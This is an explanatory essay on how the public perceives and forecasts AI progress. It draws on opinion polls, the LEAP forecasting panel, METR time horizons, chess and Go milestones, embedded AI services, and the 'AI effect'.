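Some poll questions do mention a date. Pew asked what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years, and 40% said negative, 16% positive and 31% equally positive and negative. But in 2046 people will still disagree about whether the effect was positive. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues make this point in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) about an earlier Pew survey, which asked for opinions about the future without defining a measurable outcome.

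### Polls outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In 2025 Pew published *How People Around the World View AI*, a survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea.

The polling company Ipsos found an even wider range in 2024, when it asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and in several countries, including China, its respondents are more urban, better educated and richer than the general population, so the real gap may be smaller.

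Neither question is about how fast AI will improve, and a country that welcomes AI doesn't necessarily expect faster progress. Ipsos came closer to a forecast when it asked workers how likely AI was to replace their current job within five years. About 36% thought it likely. By 2029 it will be possible to check whether AI has replaced roughly a third of those jobs. But "likely" could mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance, and each worker was predicting only their own job.

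### Asking the public for numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has collected numerical forecasts from the public since June 2025. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys the same people, so researchers can see who changes their mind and eventually who was right. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

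The experts are computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. Most of the public group had taken part in the institute's earlier projects through CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The institute invited about 2,600 of its most engaged participants. It then recruited more people with no education beyond high school and more Republicans over 50, because the first round had too few of both groups.

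The researchers weight the answers by age, gender, race, income, education and party so that the group resembles the country. If over-50s made up 30% of the sample but 45% of the adult population, each of their answers would count one and a half times. This method, called raking, adjusts for each characteristic in turn and repeats until the weighted sample matches the population on all of them.

Weighting can't correct for characteristics it doesn't include, such as willingness to spend weeks on a forecasting project. In spring 2026, 42% of the panel's public group expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with the 16% who told Pew in February that it would be positive for society. Pew's "equally positive and negative" option may explain much of the gap. But the panel's public group may also be more hopeful about AI than the general public, and if so,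 its forecasts may be more hopeful too.

Panel members take the task more seriously than people usually take a poll. In each of the first three surveys, the median time spent was 29 minutes for members of the public, 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters, while Pew aims for its surveys to take 10 to 15 minutes. The institute also shows people the current value of whatever they are predicting, and rewards them for accuracy using a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which people do best, on average, by stating what they believe.

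The best-known rule of this kind is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose you think an event is 70% likely. If you say 70%, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If you exaggerate and say 100%, it rises to 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. The incentive to be honest is weaker for distant events, because people have to wait years to learn their score.

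These are some of the median forecasts from surveys between 2025 and May 2026:

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year AI reaches 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 12% | 20% | 8% |
| Capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 | 83 GW | 92 GW | 86 GW |
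| Year by which three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that AI discovered, 2040 | 15% | 25% | 45% |

The public usually expects less AI progress than experts do. In the first three surveys, its median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. The public expected more than the experts on tiny companies, and more than the superforecasters on driverless cars.

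Experts typically predict faster AI progress than the public does, but the two groups' forecasts overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues estimate that a randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. The expert would therefore give the faster forecast in about 58 of 100 such pairs, compared with 50 if the groups were identical.

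Experts and superforecasters have also raised their expectations more than the public has. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to rate AI's impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, on which 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

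### The 80% time horizon

A model's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, because the model has to succeed four times out of five instead of half the time. When the institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The institute asked all three groups to predict the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast of 3 hours, with nearly eight months of the year left. It was still below the forecasts of experts (about 3 hours 24 minutes) and superforecasters (3 hours 30 minutes).

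The forecasts were reasonable. At METR's long-run rate for the 50% horizon, a doubling every seven months, an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April would grow to about 3.4 hours by 31 December, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. But the horizon jumps when new models arrive, and this one doubled it at once. Starting from 3.1 hours on 8 May, the same rate gives about 6.7 hours by the end of the year. The year-end figure may still understate what AI can do, since METR warns that it sometimes skips models or measures them long after their release.

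The three groups' forecasts for 2026 were within half an hour of each other, but they differed by nine years on when a model would have an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median forecast was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

Going from a three-hour horizon to an eight-hour one takes about 1.4 doublings, or ten months at METR's long-run rate. Together, the public's two forecasts imply that the horizon would double in about eight months during 2026 and then take roughly another ten years to go from three hours to eight. The experts' forecasts also imply a slowdown, but a much milder one.

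Some people may have predicted such a sharp slowdown because they expect AI to run into obstacles, and some because they don't think in doublings. Others may have answered the two questions in different ways. For the end of 2026, everyone could start from the current 1.5 hours and adjust it a little, which would also explain why the groups gave such similar answers. For the eight-hour question, they had to choose a year, and "a machine that reliably does a day's work" may have sounded far in the future.

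The limits of measurement are also a reason to choose a later date. A model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a much longer 50% horizon, probably beyond the 16 hours at which METR stops trusting its measurements. A forecaster could reasonably think that AI would manage such tasks in 2027 and that nobody could measure it until later. But this seems more likely to have influenced superforecasters than the public, and superforecasters gave the earliest date.

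### The question about scenarios

The institute misinterpreted one of the panel's most quoted results. The first survey described three ways AI might develop by 2030, ranging from a slow scenario, in which it is a useful assistant, to a rapid one, in which it outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

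The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened, not how likely that scenario was. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal shows why the two answers can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, perhaps because some panellists are easily impressed. She should then expect about 36% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). Reporting that 36% as the probability of rapid progress would make her seem much more confident of it than she is.

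We can't infer what experts believed from the published 23%, because nobody knows how they interpreted the question. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted he had misread it. The public received the same question, and titotal doubts that many of them understood it.

The institute corrected its paper and its announcement. The paper now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the best match. Its researchers defended the design, saying that they can score forecasts of the panel's future vote, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They also pointed out that their main findings rested on other evidence. That is fair, since the error does not affect the forecasts of time horizons and driverless cars. But the survey had few broad questions about AI progress, and readers were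 most likely to quote this one. titotal suggests asking people directly for their probability and adding a separate question that the institute can score.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that the slow scenario already included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and that respondents had no slower option. The researchers replied that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. Both replies may be right, but then "slow" covers everything from a complete halt to progress that other people would call impressive.

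### Are the public's forecasts worse?

On general questions, the public predicts less accurately than tournament participants. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared its participants with a sample of educated members of the public across all topics. The public's scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, roughly the gap between the middle of the field and the bottom 3%.

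A crowd predicts much better than most of its members. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing AI systems with people, uses questions about many kinds of real events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives the public's median forecast a Brier score of 0.145 on one version of the benchmark and the superforecasters' median 0.111. The gap is modest, since forecasters who were always about 38 and 33 percentage points off would get those scores. The public's median also drew on more answers, about 49 per question compared with eight for the superforecasters. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the public's median had ranked just behind the superforecasters a year earlier, but AI systems have since overtaken it.

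People who forecast well in general don't necessarily forecast AI well. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, but superforecasters did worse on AI. The institute also found that a formula predicting no change beat the individual forecasters, largely because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved. Caution works well on such questions, but AI benchmark scores jumped, so predicting no change there would have been badly wrong. The habits that make people good forecasters in general may therefore have made them too sceptical about AI.

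Both the public and the experts seem to underestimate AI capabilities, the public by more. Two examples are the 80% time horizon and the FrontierMath benchmark. In 2025 the median expert predicted a best FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. The best score was already about 41% by the end of 2025, so the public's forecast implied a gain of only nine more points in five years.

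In a 2025 Pew survey, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the AI experts surveyed. Many people seem to expect less capable AI than experts do, but more harm to workers. These beliefs are compatible, since a company can replace staff with a mediocre system. Nobody yet knows whether the public or the experts are right about jobs.

It is hard to show that experts are any better than the public at judging the largest claims about AI. The median expert on the panel thinks there is an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median expert thinks it will probably be around 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts cannot have a track record on such questions,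 so there is no good way to check their confidence. It adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. An expert who has correctly predicted benchmark results a year ahead deserves some extra trust about 2050, but probably not much. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relation to beliefs about long-term risks.

### How news reaches expectations

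Few people read benchmark results, so the public's expectations of AI may come partly from the news. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of the University of Oxford analysed 760 articles about AI published by six British news outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government.

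Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) found something similar in articles published by five American newspapers between 2009 and 2018. The articles mostly treated AI as a business or technology story and mentioned its benefits more often than its risks, though they tended to be more specific about the risks. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and reporters now write far more about lawsuits, hacking and layoffs, so these proportions may no longer hold.

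Companies can therefore influence which AI stories people hear, but not necessarily whether people believe the dates they predict. Murphy and colleagues note that the heads of leading AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The public usually expects slower progress than experts do, though it would expect faster progress if it simply accepted those predictions. People may have heard the dates and discounted them as sales talk.

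News coverage can also strip the caveats from careful forecasts. In early 2026 the institute published a summary of a survey about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment, which supplies the superforecasters and so has an interest in how people see them, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report was very different from the summary. It also complained that journalists get excited about each new benchmark result and the nuance disappears. But the 23% mistake shows that caveats can be lost before a journalist is involved.

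Experiments can show whether coverage changes beliefs, because researchers randomly assign what people read. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, showing them headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its present harms, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater worry.

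So headlines can affect what people fear. The experiments measured concern shortly after people had read a few headlines, and participants didn't predict what AI would be able to do or when. In a similar experiment, researchers could show people a company's forecast, an expert panel's forecast or neither, and then ask them what year AI will complete eight-hour tasks.

Most of the other evidence is correlational. Americans heard more about AI and became more worried about it between 2022 and 2026, but ChatGPT was spreading over the same years, and people may have worried because of what they saw at work or at school. News organisations also write about what already worries their readers, so the influence can run the other way. The timing also doesn't fit a simple account in which hearing more about AI makes people more worried. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Americans who had heard a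 lot about AI rose from 33% to 47%, while the share telling Pew they were more concerned than excited stayed at about half.

In Pew's 2026 survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over, although younger adults use chatbots much more. Using AI may make people more pessimistic about it, or young people may worry more because most of their careers are still ahead of them. A poll taken at one time can't show which explanation is right.

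## Games seen by everyone and services noticed by few

Most people judge AI by the AI they notice, which is only part of the AI they use. A *visible application* is one that people recognise as AI, such as a game match or a chatbot. An *embedded application* is AI that works inside another service, usually without a label, as in spam filtering or route planning. The same technology can be either. Speech recognition is visible when someone asks Siri for the football results and embedded when a video site adds captions automatically.

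AI is easy to notice when a person competes against a machine on a particular date, one side plainly wins, and somebody calls the machine AI. Having a date lets newspapers report the event.

| Application | Date | Human opponent | Result | Called AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, chess | May 1997 | Garry Kasparov | 3½–2½ | By the press, but not by IBM |
| Watson, *Jeopardy!* | February 2011 | Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter | $77,147 to $24,000 and $21,600 | Yes |
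| AlphaGo, Go | March 2016 | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | Yes |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | None | None | Yes |
| Speech recognition, translation | None | None | None | Sometimes |
| Spam filtering, search ranking, fraud detection, route planning | None | None | None | Rarely |

The press can treat a machine as AI even when its maker says it isn't. IBM said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, because it relied on computing speed and fairly simple rules for judging positions. Newsweek still put Kasparov on its cover with the headline "The Brain's Last Stand".

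ChatGPT has probably changed people's idea of AI more than all three matches did. Anyone could try it, so people didn't need to watch it play a champion to see what it could do. Vogels (2023) reports in *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* that it passed 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. In March 2023, 58% of American adults had heard of it, but few had used it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% had used it by February 2026.

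### Services that improve without an event

AI built into everyday services can improve just as much without any one moment of victory. Google reported that its speech recognition got 23% of words wrong in 2013, 8% in 2015 and 4.9% in 2017. In those four years, dictation went from a nuisance to something people could use for a whole message.

Card companies have used neural networks to spot fraud since the early 1990s. A program scores each payment by how unusual it looks for that customer, and the bank blocks or checks the ones with high scores. Customers notice this only when the bank stops a payment, often one they made themselves.

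Search and email also rely on AI that few users notice. In 2019 Google began using a language model called BERT to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Google also said in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox. Users tend to notice a spam filter only when it lets through an advertisement or sends a friend's invitation to the wrong folder. People who notice embedded AI mainly when it goes wrong may think it is worse than it is.

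Route planning draws on AI research, but drivers are unlikely to think of it as AI. Many route planners use variations of A*, a method that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published in 1968 while working on Shakey, one of the first robots that could plan its own actions. In 2020 Google and DeepMind said that neural networks had made predicted arrival times in Google Maps up to 50% more accurate in some cities.

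Embedded applications can also improve suddenly. In November 2016 Google moved several of Google Translate's main languages to a neural network, which made about 60% fewer errors than the old system in the company's tests. Jun Rekimoto, a computer scientist in Tokyo, noticed within days and began comparing translations of Hemingway. Google Translate had hundreds of millions of users, but far fewer people remember this big improvement than AlphaGo's match the same year, which had a human opponent.

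### Why researchers chose games

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, explained the appeal of chess in a 1950 paper. The allowed moves and the goal are exactly defined, the game is neither trivial nor too difficult, and people generally think that playing it well takes thought.

The rules of a game also determine who won, so a program can check the result without a person, adjust its play, and try again as often as its owners can pay for the computing.

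AlphaGo's first neural network learned to predict experts' next moves from 30 million positions in human games. The program then played against itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves that had led to wins. A second network learned to estimate which side would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo used the first network to pick a few promising moves and the second to evaluate the positions they led to, so it had to examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. A 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. It played itself 4.9 million times in three days, then won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

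Medicine offers none of these advantages. Nobody knows all the rules by which the body works, a treatment may take years to succeed or fail, and a program can't practise on millions of patients as it can on millions of games. The plain score that lets a program train itself at a game also lets spectators follow the match. So for decades the public mostly saw AI doing the kind of task that suited it best, which made it look more capable than it was elsewhere.

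Beating a champion shows that a machine can play that game extremely well under the conditions of the match. People tend to infer broader abilities because a human champion would have them. Someone who becomes world chess champion can also hold a conversation, read a contract and find the way home. Deep Blue couldn't have played draughts without a new program.

A victory doesn't even show that the machine is good at every part of its game. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program played Go poorly, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by steering the game into a rare kind of position that KataGo misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help.

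### One match and thirty years of ratings

Chess ratings make it possible to compare what programs could do with what the public saw. The rating system, devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score. A player rated R can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400)) points per game against an opponent rated S, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Equally rated players expect 0.5 points each, and a player rated 400 points higher than the opponent expects about 0.91.

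| Year | Program | Approximate rating | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack VI | 1,400 | Played in amateur tournaments |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2,000 | Lost a match to David Levy, an international master, but won a game |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,250 | Became the first program with the title of US master |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2,550 | Beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, in a tournament |
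| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2,850 | Beat the world champion |

The best chess programs gained about 1,450 points in 30 years, or 48 a year. Progress was slowest between 1988 and 1997, at about 33 points a year, and fastest between 1983 and 1988, at about 60. In a 2013 study of several kinds of software, Katja Grace also found that chess programs had gained around 50 points a year over four decades. Her noisy estimates suggested that faster hardware accounted for about half of that gain.

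These ratings are rough. The early ones are American ratings, which don't match international ones exactly. Deep Blue's comes from only six games, too few to fix a rating to within 100 points. But an error of 100 points wouldn't mean that the 1,450-point rise was really a standstill followed by a sudden jump.

The public mostly saw Kasparov's matches. He beat Deep Thought 2–0 in 1989 and Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, then lost to Deep Blue in 1997. Someone who followed only these results would have thought computers couldn't play top-level chess and then suddenly could.

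A simplified example shows why steady progress looks like this. Suppose the champion's rating stays at 2,800 and the best program gains 50 points every year. The table shows the program's expected score per game and its chance of winning at least four games out of six, ignoring draws.

| Time | Program's rating | Expected score per game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years before they are equal | 1,800 | 0.3% | Almost zero |
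| 10 years before | 2,300 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 5 years before | 2,550 | 19% | 1.5% |
| Equal | 2,800 | 50% | 34% |
| 5 years after | 3,050 | 81% | 91% |
| 10 years after | 3,300 | 95% | 99.7% |

The program improves at a constant rate. But if journalists arrange a match every ten years, starting 15 years before the program equals the champion, they will probably report two crushing defeats and then a crushing victory. They learn only whether the program is better or worse than the champion, and that can change only once if the program keeps improving.

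The spectators' impression was right in one sense, though, because for some purposes the threshold is what matters. For decades no machine could beat the world champion, and then one could. A player rated 1,600 would have had a different experience, since the best program probably passed that level in the early 1970s. An average player who bought a chess computer in the 1980s may have been less surprised by Deep Blue's victory than people who had never played against a machine.

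Public attention also faded while the programs kept improving. IBM refused Kasparov a rematch and retired Deep Blue. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary personal computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. A phone that could beat grandmasters was arguably a bigger change than a specially built supercomputer that could beat Kasparov, but it made much less news.

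Go fits this explanation less well, because spectators who thought Go programs had suddenly become much better in 2016 were largely right. When DeepMind tested AlphaGo against the other leading programs, it won 494 games out of 495, which suggests that it was a leap. Earlier games against professionals are weaker evidence of steady progress. In 2008 a program called MoGo beat a professional who had given it nine stones, a huge head start, and by 2013 Crazy Stone needed only four. A straight line through those two results would have had programs playing professionals as equals around 2017, making AlphaGo's 2016 victory only a little early, but two games against different professionals on different hardware can't establish a trend.

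ChatGPT's launch resembles the chess case more closely. Jan Leike, who worked on it at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that it wasn't fundamentally more capable than earlier systems, and that the same basic models had been available to programmers for almost a year. OpenAI had made them easier to talk to and put them on a free website. The sudden change in November 2022 was mostly in deployment, but many people experienced it as a sudden change in capability.

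### The first-step objection

In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early and persistent critic of AI, argued that success at games and puzzles was very little evidence that machines would become intelligent. He later called the opposite view the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early critic of machine translation. The fallacy is to assume that a program that does a little of what intelligent people do must be partway to intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

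The objection applies however well a program plays, because even a perfect chess program might use a method that doesn't work for anything else. Dreyfus thought this likely because everyday intelligence depends on knowing what matters in a situation, and everyday situations have no rulebook. In chess, the programmer has already decided what matters, since only the board, the clock and a few facts about earlier moves count.

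The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus lost a chess game to the program Mac Hack in 1967. His opponents enjoyed the loss, but it had no bearing on his argument about tasks other than chess.

Deep Blue and Watson mostly support his view. Deep Blue's special chips did nothing but chess. Watson could find a short answer to a trivia question, but IBM couldn't make it a successful medical adviser. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one correct response that the host can check, whereas a patient's records may be incomplete or contradictory, and there may be no single right treatment.

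Defenders of game research reply that its methods later fed other work. Their best-known example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of chemical units. DeepMind set up the protein team in 2016, soon after AlphaGo's victory. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable with laboratory results. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

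AlphaFold is weaker evidence than it looks, because it learned mainly from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had already determined, together with the sequences of related proteins. Unlike AlphaGo, it didn't play against itself or search through possible moves. What DeepMind carried over from games was money, computers, expertise in training large neural networks, and a preference for problems with a clear score.

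Other DeepMind systems used the game methods directly. AlphaTensor treated the search for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers as a one-player game in which fewer steps earned a better score. In 2022 it found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids in 47 multiplications instead of 49, for arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. AlphaDev used a similar approach to find faster ways of sorting short lists, and the maintainers of a widely used programming library adopted its results. Developers also had the reasoning models described earlier practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

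Dreyfus was right that winning a game doesn't put a machine on the road to general intelligence, but he was wrong if he meant that the methods would lead nowhere. They have worked on problems that researchers could turn into something like a game, with definite moves and an automatic score, and there are many more of these than a sceptic in 1967 would have guessed. People still dispute how much of ordinary life can be turned into such a problem. AlphaFold doesn't settle this, because CASP gave its designers the kind of score that everyday life lacks.

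### Who knows they are using AI?

If embedded applications are hard to notice, surveys should find many people using AI without knowing it. The best-known evidence comes from a survey by the polling company Gallup and the Telescope Foundation, which invests in technology it considers responsible. The survey covered 3,975 American adults between 26 November and 4 December 2024, with a margin of error of up to 2.6 percentage points (Gallup, 2025).

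Maese, in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, explains the method. Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". It asked people whether they had used some kind of AI-enabled product in the past seven days, and 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% weren't sure. It also asked whether they had used any of six kinds of product that it counted as AI-enabled:

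| Product | Used in the past week |
|---|---|
| Weather apps or websites | 87% |
| Streaming services | 83% |
| Online shopping | 82% |
| Social media | 81% |
| Navigation | 81% |
| Personal virtual assistants, such as Siri or Alexa | 50% |

Of all respondents, 99% had used at least one of the services and 83% had used at least four. The widely quoted figure that 64% of Americans don't realise they use AI combines the 50% who said no with the 14% who weren't sure.

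Journalists have reported the result inconsistently. Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* (2025) reversed it, reporting that 64% had said they used products with AI. Jones (2025) wrote in *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps* that most respondents recognised AI in assistants such as Siri, but fewer recognised it in weather apps, maps and streaming. Maese writes that many people did not recognise it even in assistants.

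According to Gallup, 71% of people who said they had used AI used assistants, as did 35% of those who said they hadn't and 47% of those who weren't sure. These figures suggest that only about 51% of assistant users had said they had used AI, and some of them may have been thinking of ChatGPT.

This is also a problem for Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, which describes the 36% as people who realise that the listed products use AI. A person who used ChatGPT on Tuesday could truthfully say yes without knowing that Netflix uses AI to recommend films. But the 64% includes people who said only that they weren't sure. The 64% may therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of how many people don't know that everyday apps contain AI.

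The Pew Research Center had tried a more direct test in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, by giving 11,004 American adults a six-question quiz (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023, *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*). Three in ten answered all six questions correctly, and the average score was 3.7. The share who answered correctly was 68% for fitness trackers, 65% for customer service chatbots, 64% for shopping recommendations, 62% for security cameras that recognise faces, 57% for playlist recommendations and 51% for spam filters.

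The quiz made AI easier to spot than it is in real life. Pew Research Center's *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life* reproduces the questions, each with four possible answers and "not sure". For email, the options were marking a message as read, scheduling one to send later, sorting messages by date and categorising one as spam. Someone who had never wondered whether spam filters use AI could still choose the right answer because the other three sounded simpler. If everyone who didn't know had guessed at random, about 35% would have known the answer. The true figure is probably between 35% and 51%, because some people chose "not sure" instead of guessing.

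Pew has since repeated another question, about how often people think they interact with AI. In December 2022, 27% said at least several times a day. Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, a chapter of an April 2025 report, gives the same figure, but the share had risen to 36% when Gottfried and colleagues asked in February 2026.

The rise is probably due more to chatbots than to a better understanding of spam filters. But only 16% of adults told Pew in 2026 that they used chatbots several times a day or more, so at least 20% of adults must have been counting some other kind of AI. They may have meant the AI summaries above search results, which are labeled, or AI embedded in other products.

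For its April 2025 report, Pew also surveyed AI experts, 79% of whom thought that people in the United States interacted with AI at least several times a day. Pew concluded that experts believe the public engages with AI more than it reports. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, concluded nearly the opposite, that experts "grossly overestimate" how important AI is to the typical American. Neither conclusion follows from the 79% and the 27%. Pew asked experts about people in general and the public about themselves, and the 79% is a share of experts, not their estimate of how many Americans use AI that often. AI could also run all day on a typical phone without mattering much to its owner.

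### Unaware, or using another definition?

Suppose someone checks the weather forecast on her phone and tells Gallup that she hasn't used AI this week. She may not know how the app works, or she may know that computers produce forecasts but not think of that as AI.

In late 2024 she would have had a good case. The main forecasts still came from physical simulations, in which a computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Forecasters used machine learning mostly to correct the results. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts didn't put its own AI forecasting model into regular operation until February 2025, nearly three months after Gallup's survey. Gallup's definition doesn't settle the matter, because it's unclear whether predicting tomorrow's rain normally requires human intelligence or a supercomputer.

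Leaving out weather apps would hardly change Gallup's main finding. The 83% who had used at least four of the six products must have used at least three of the other five. Recommendations on social media and streaming services clearly do rely on machine learning. But a viewer might accept that Netflix uses AI to recommend films without thinking that she "used an AI-enabled product" when she watched one.

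Experts disagree about borderline cases too. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, asked 98 AI researchers whether various technologies were AI, without giving them a definition. For Siri, 93% said yes, compared with 80% for cameras that read number plates and only 60% for the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. So a member of the public who doesn't call a weather app AI isn't necessarily ignorant.

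Krafft and colleagues also found that researchers tended to define AI by how well a system achieves a goal, while policy documents more often compared it with human thought or behaviour. Definitions based on what a system does include more of the technology already in use. People who picture AI as human-like will tend to leave out a spam filter, however much they know about it. Some may have called such tools AI until they became routine.

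But a different definition can't be the whole explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence across Europe*, Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,006 people in eight European countries in June 2021. They first gave everyone the same definition of AI, "computer systems that can perform tasks that usually require intelligence", with examples such as planning and learning, then asked which applications on a list might contain AI. Only about half picked search engines, navigation apps or product recommendations, although all of these fit the definition.

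People also made the opposite mistake. Nearly a third of the respondents (32.6%) said that calculators might contain AI, only slightly fewer than picked search engines, and 26.3% said the same of text editors. If people were confidently applying a narrow definition of their own, they would have rejected calculators too. The answers look more like reasonable guesses by people with no settled view, and half of the respondents said they knew little or nothing about AI. Calculators also arguably fit the definition they had just read, since arithmetic required intelligence until machines could do it.

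Surveys with a commercial sponsor can exaggerate how much AI use goes unnoticed by defining AI broadly. Scripps News' *Survey reveals hidden ways AI runs daily phone features* describes a survey of 2,000 adults that Talker Research carried out for Samsung, which sells phones with AI features. In the survey, 51% didn't think they used AI on their phone, but 86% said they used common AI tools daily once they saw a list. The list included automatic screen brightness, which at its simplest needs only a light sensor and a rule. Respondents who didn't think they used AI may have defined it more narrowly than the survey did.

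Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and their shares probably vary by product. Disagreement about definitions matters most for weather apps and screen brightness. Lack of knowledge probably matters most for spam filters and recommendations, which learn from enormous numbers of examples out of users' sight. Pollsters could separate the two by asking whether an app learns from past data, and then whether the respondent would call that AI. Someone who answered yes and then no would be using a different definition, while someone who answered no to the first question would be mistaken about the app.

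The distinction between not noticing AI and not calling it AI matters less for perceived progress than for efforts to correct people's picture of AI by telling them where it is used. A woman who knows how her spam filter works but doesn't call it AI will leave its improvements out of her picture of AI, and so will a neighbour who has never thought about it. Telling them that the filter uses AI might teach the neighbour something, but the woman has already heard this and disagrees about the word. In Samsung's survey, only a quarter of those who discovered that they regularly used AI said it made them think better of AI.

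## Why solved problems stop being called AI

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop calling a task AI, or a sign of intelligence, once machines can do it. Someone who doesn't call her spam filter AI may have changed her mind once machines became good at sorting mail, or she may always have defined the term narrowly. If the tendency is strong, AI can seem stuck even to people who follow it closely, because they stop counting each success as AI.

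### The history of a complaint

AI researchers were already complaining in the early 1970s that solved problems stop being called AI. In *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Garson O'Toole (2024) dates 15 versions of the complaint. In the earliest, from 1971, the British researcher Donald Michie credits Bertram Raphael with saying that AI is a collective name for problems we can't yet solve properly by computer. Raphael helped invent A*, a route-finding method that few drivers now think of as AI.

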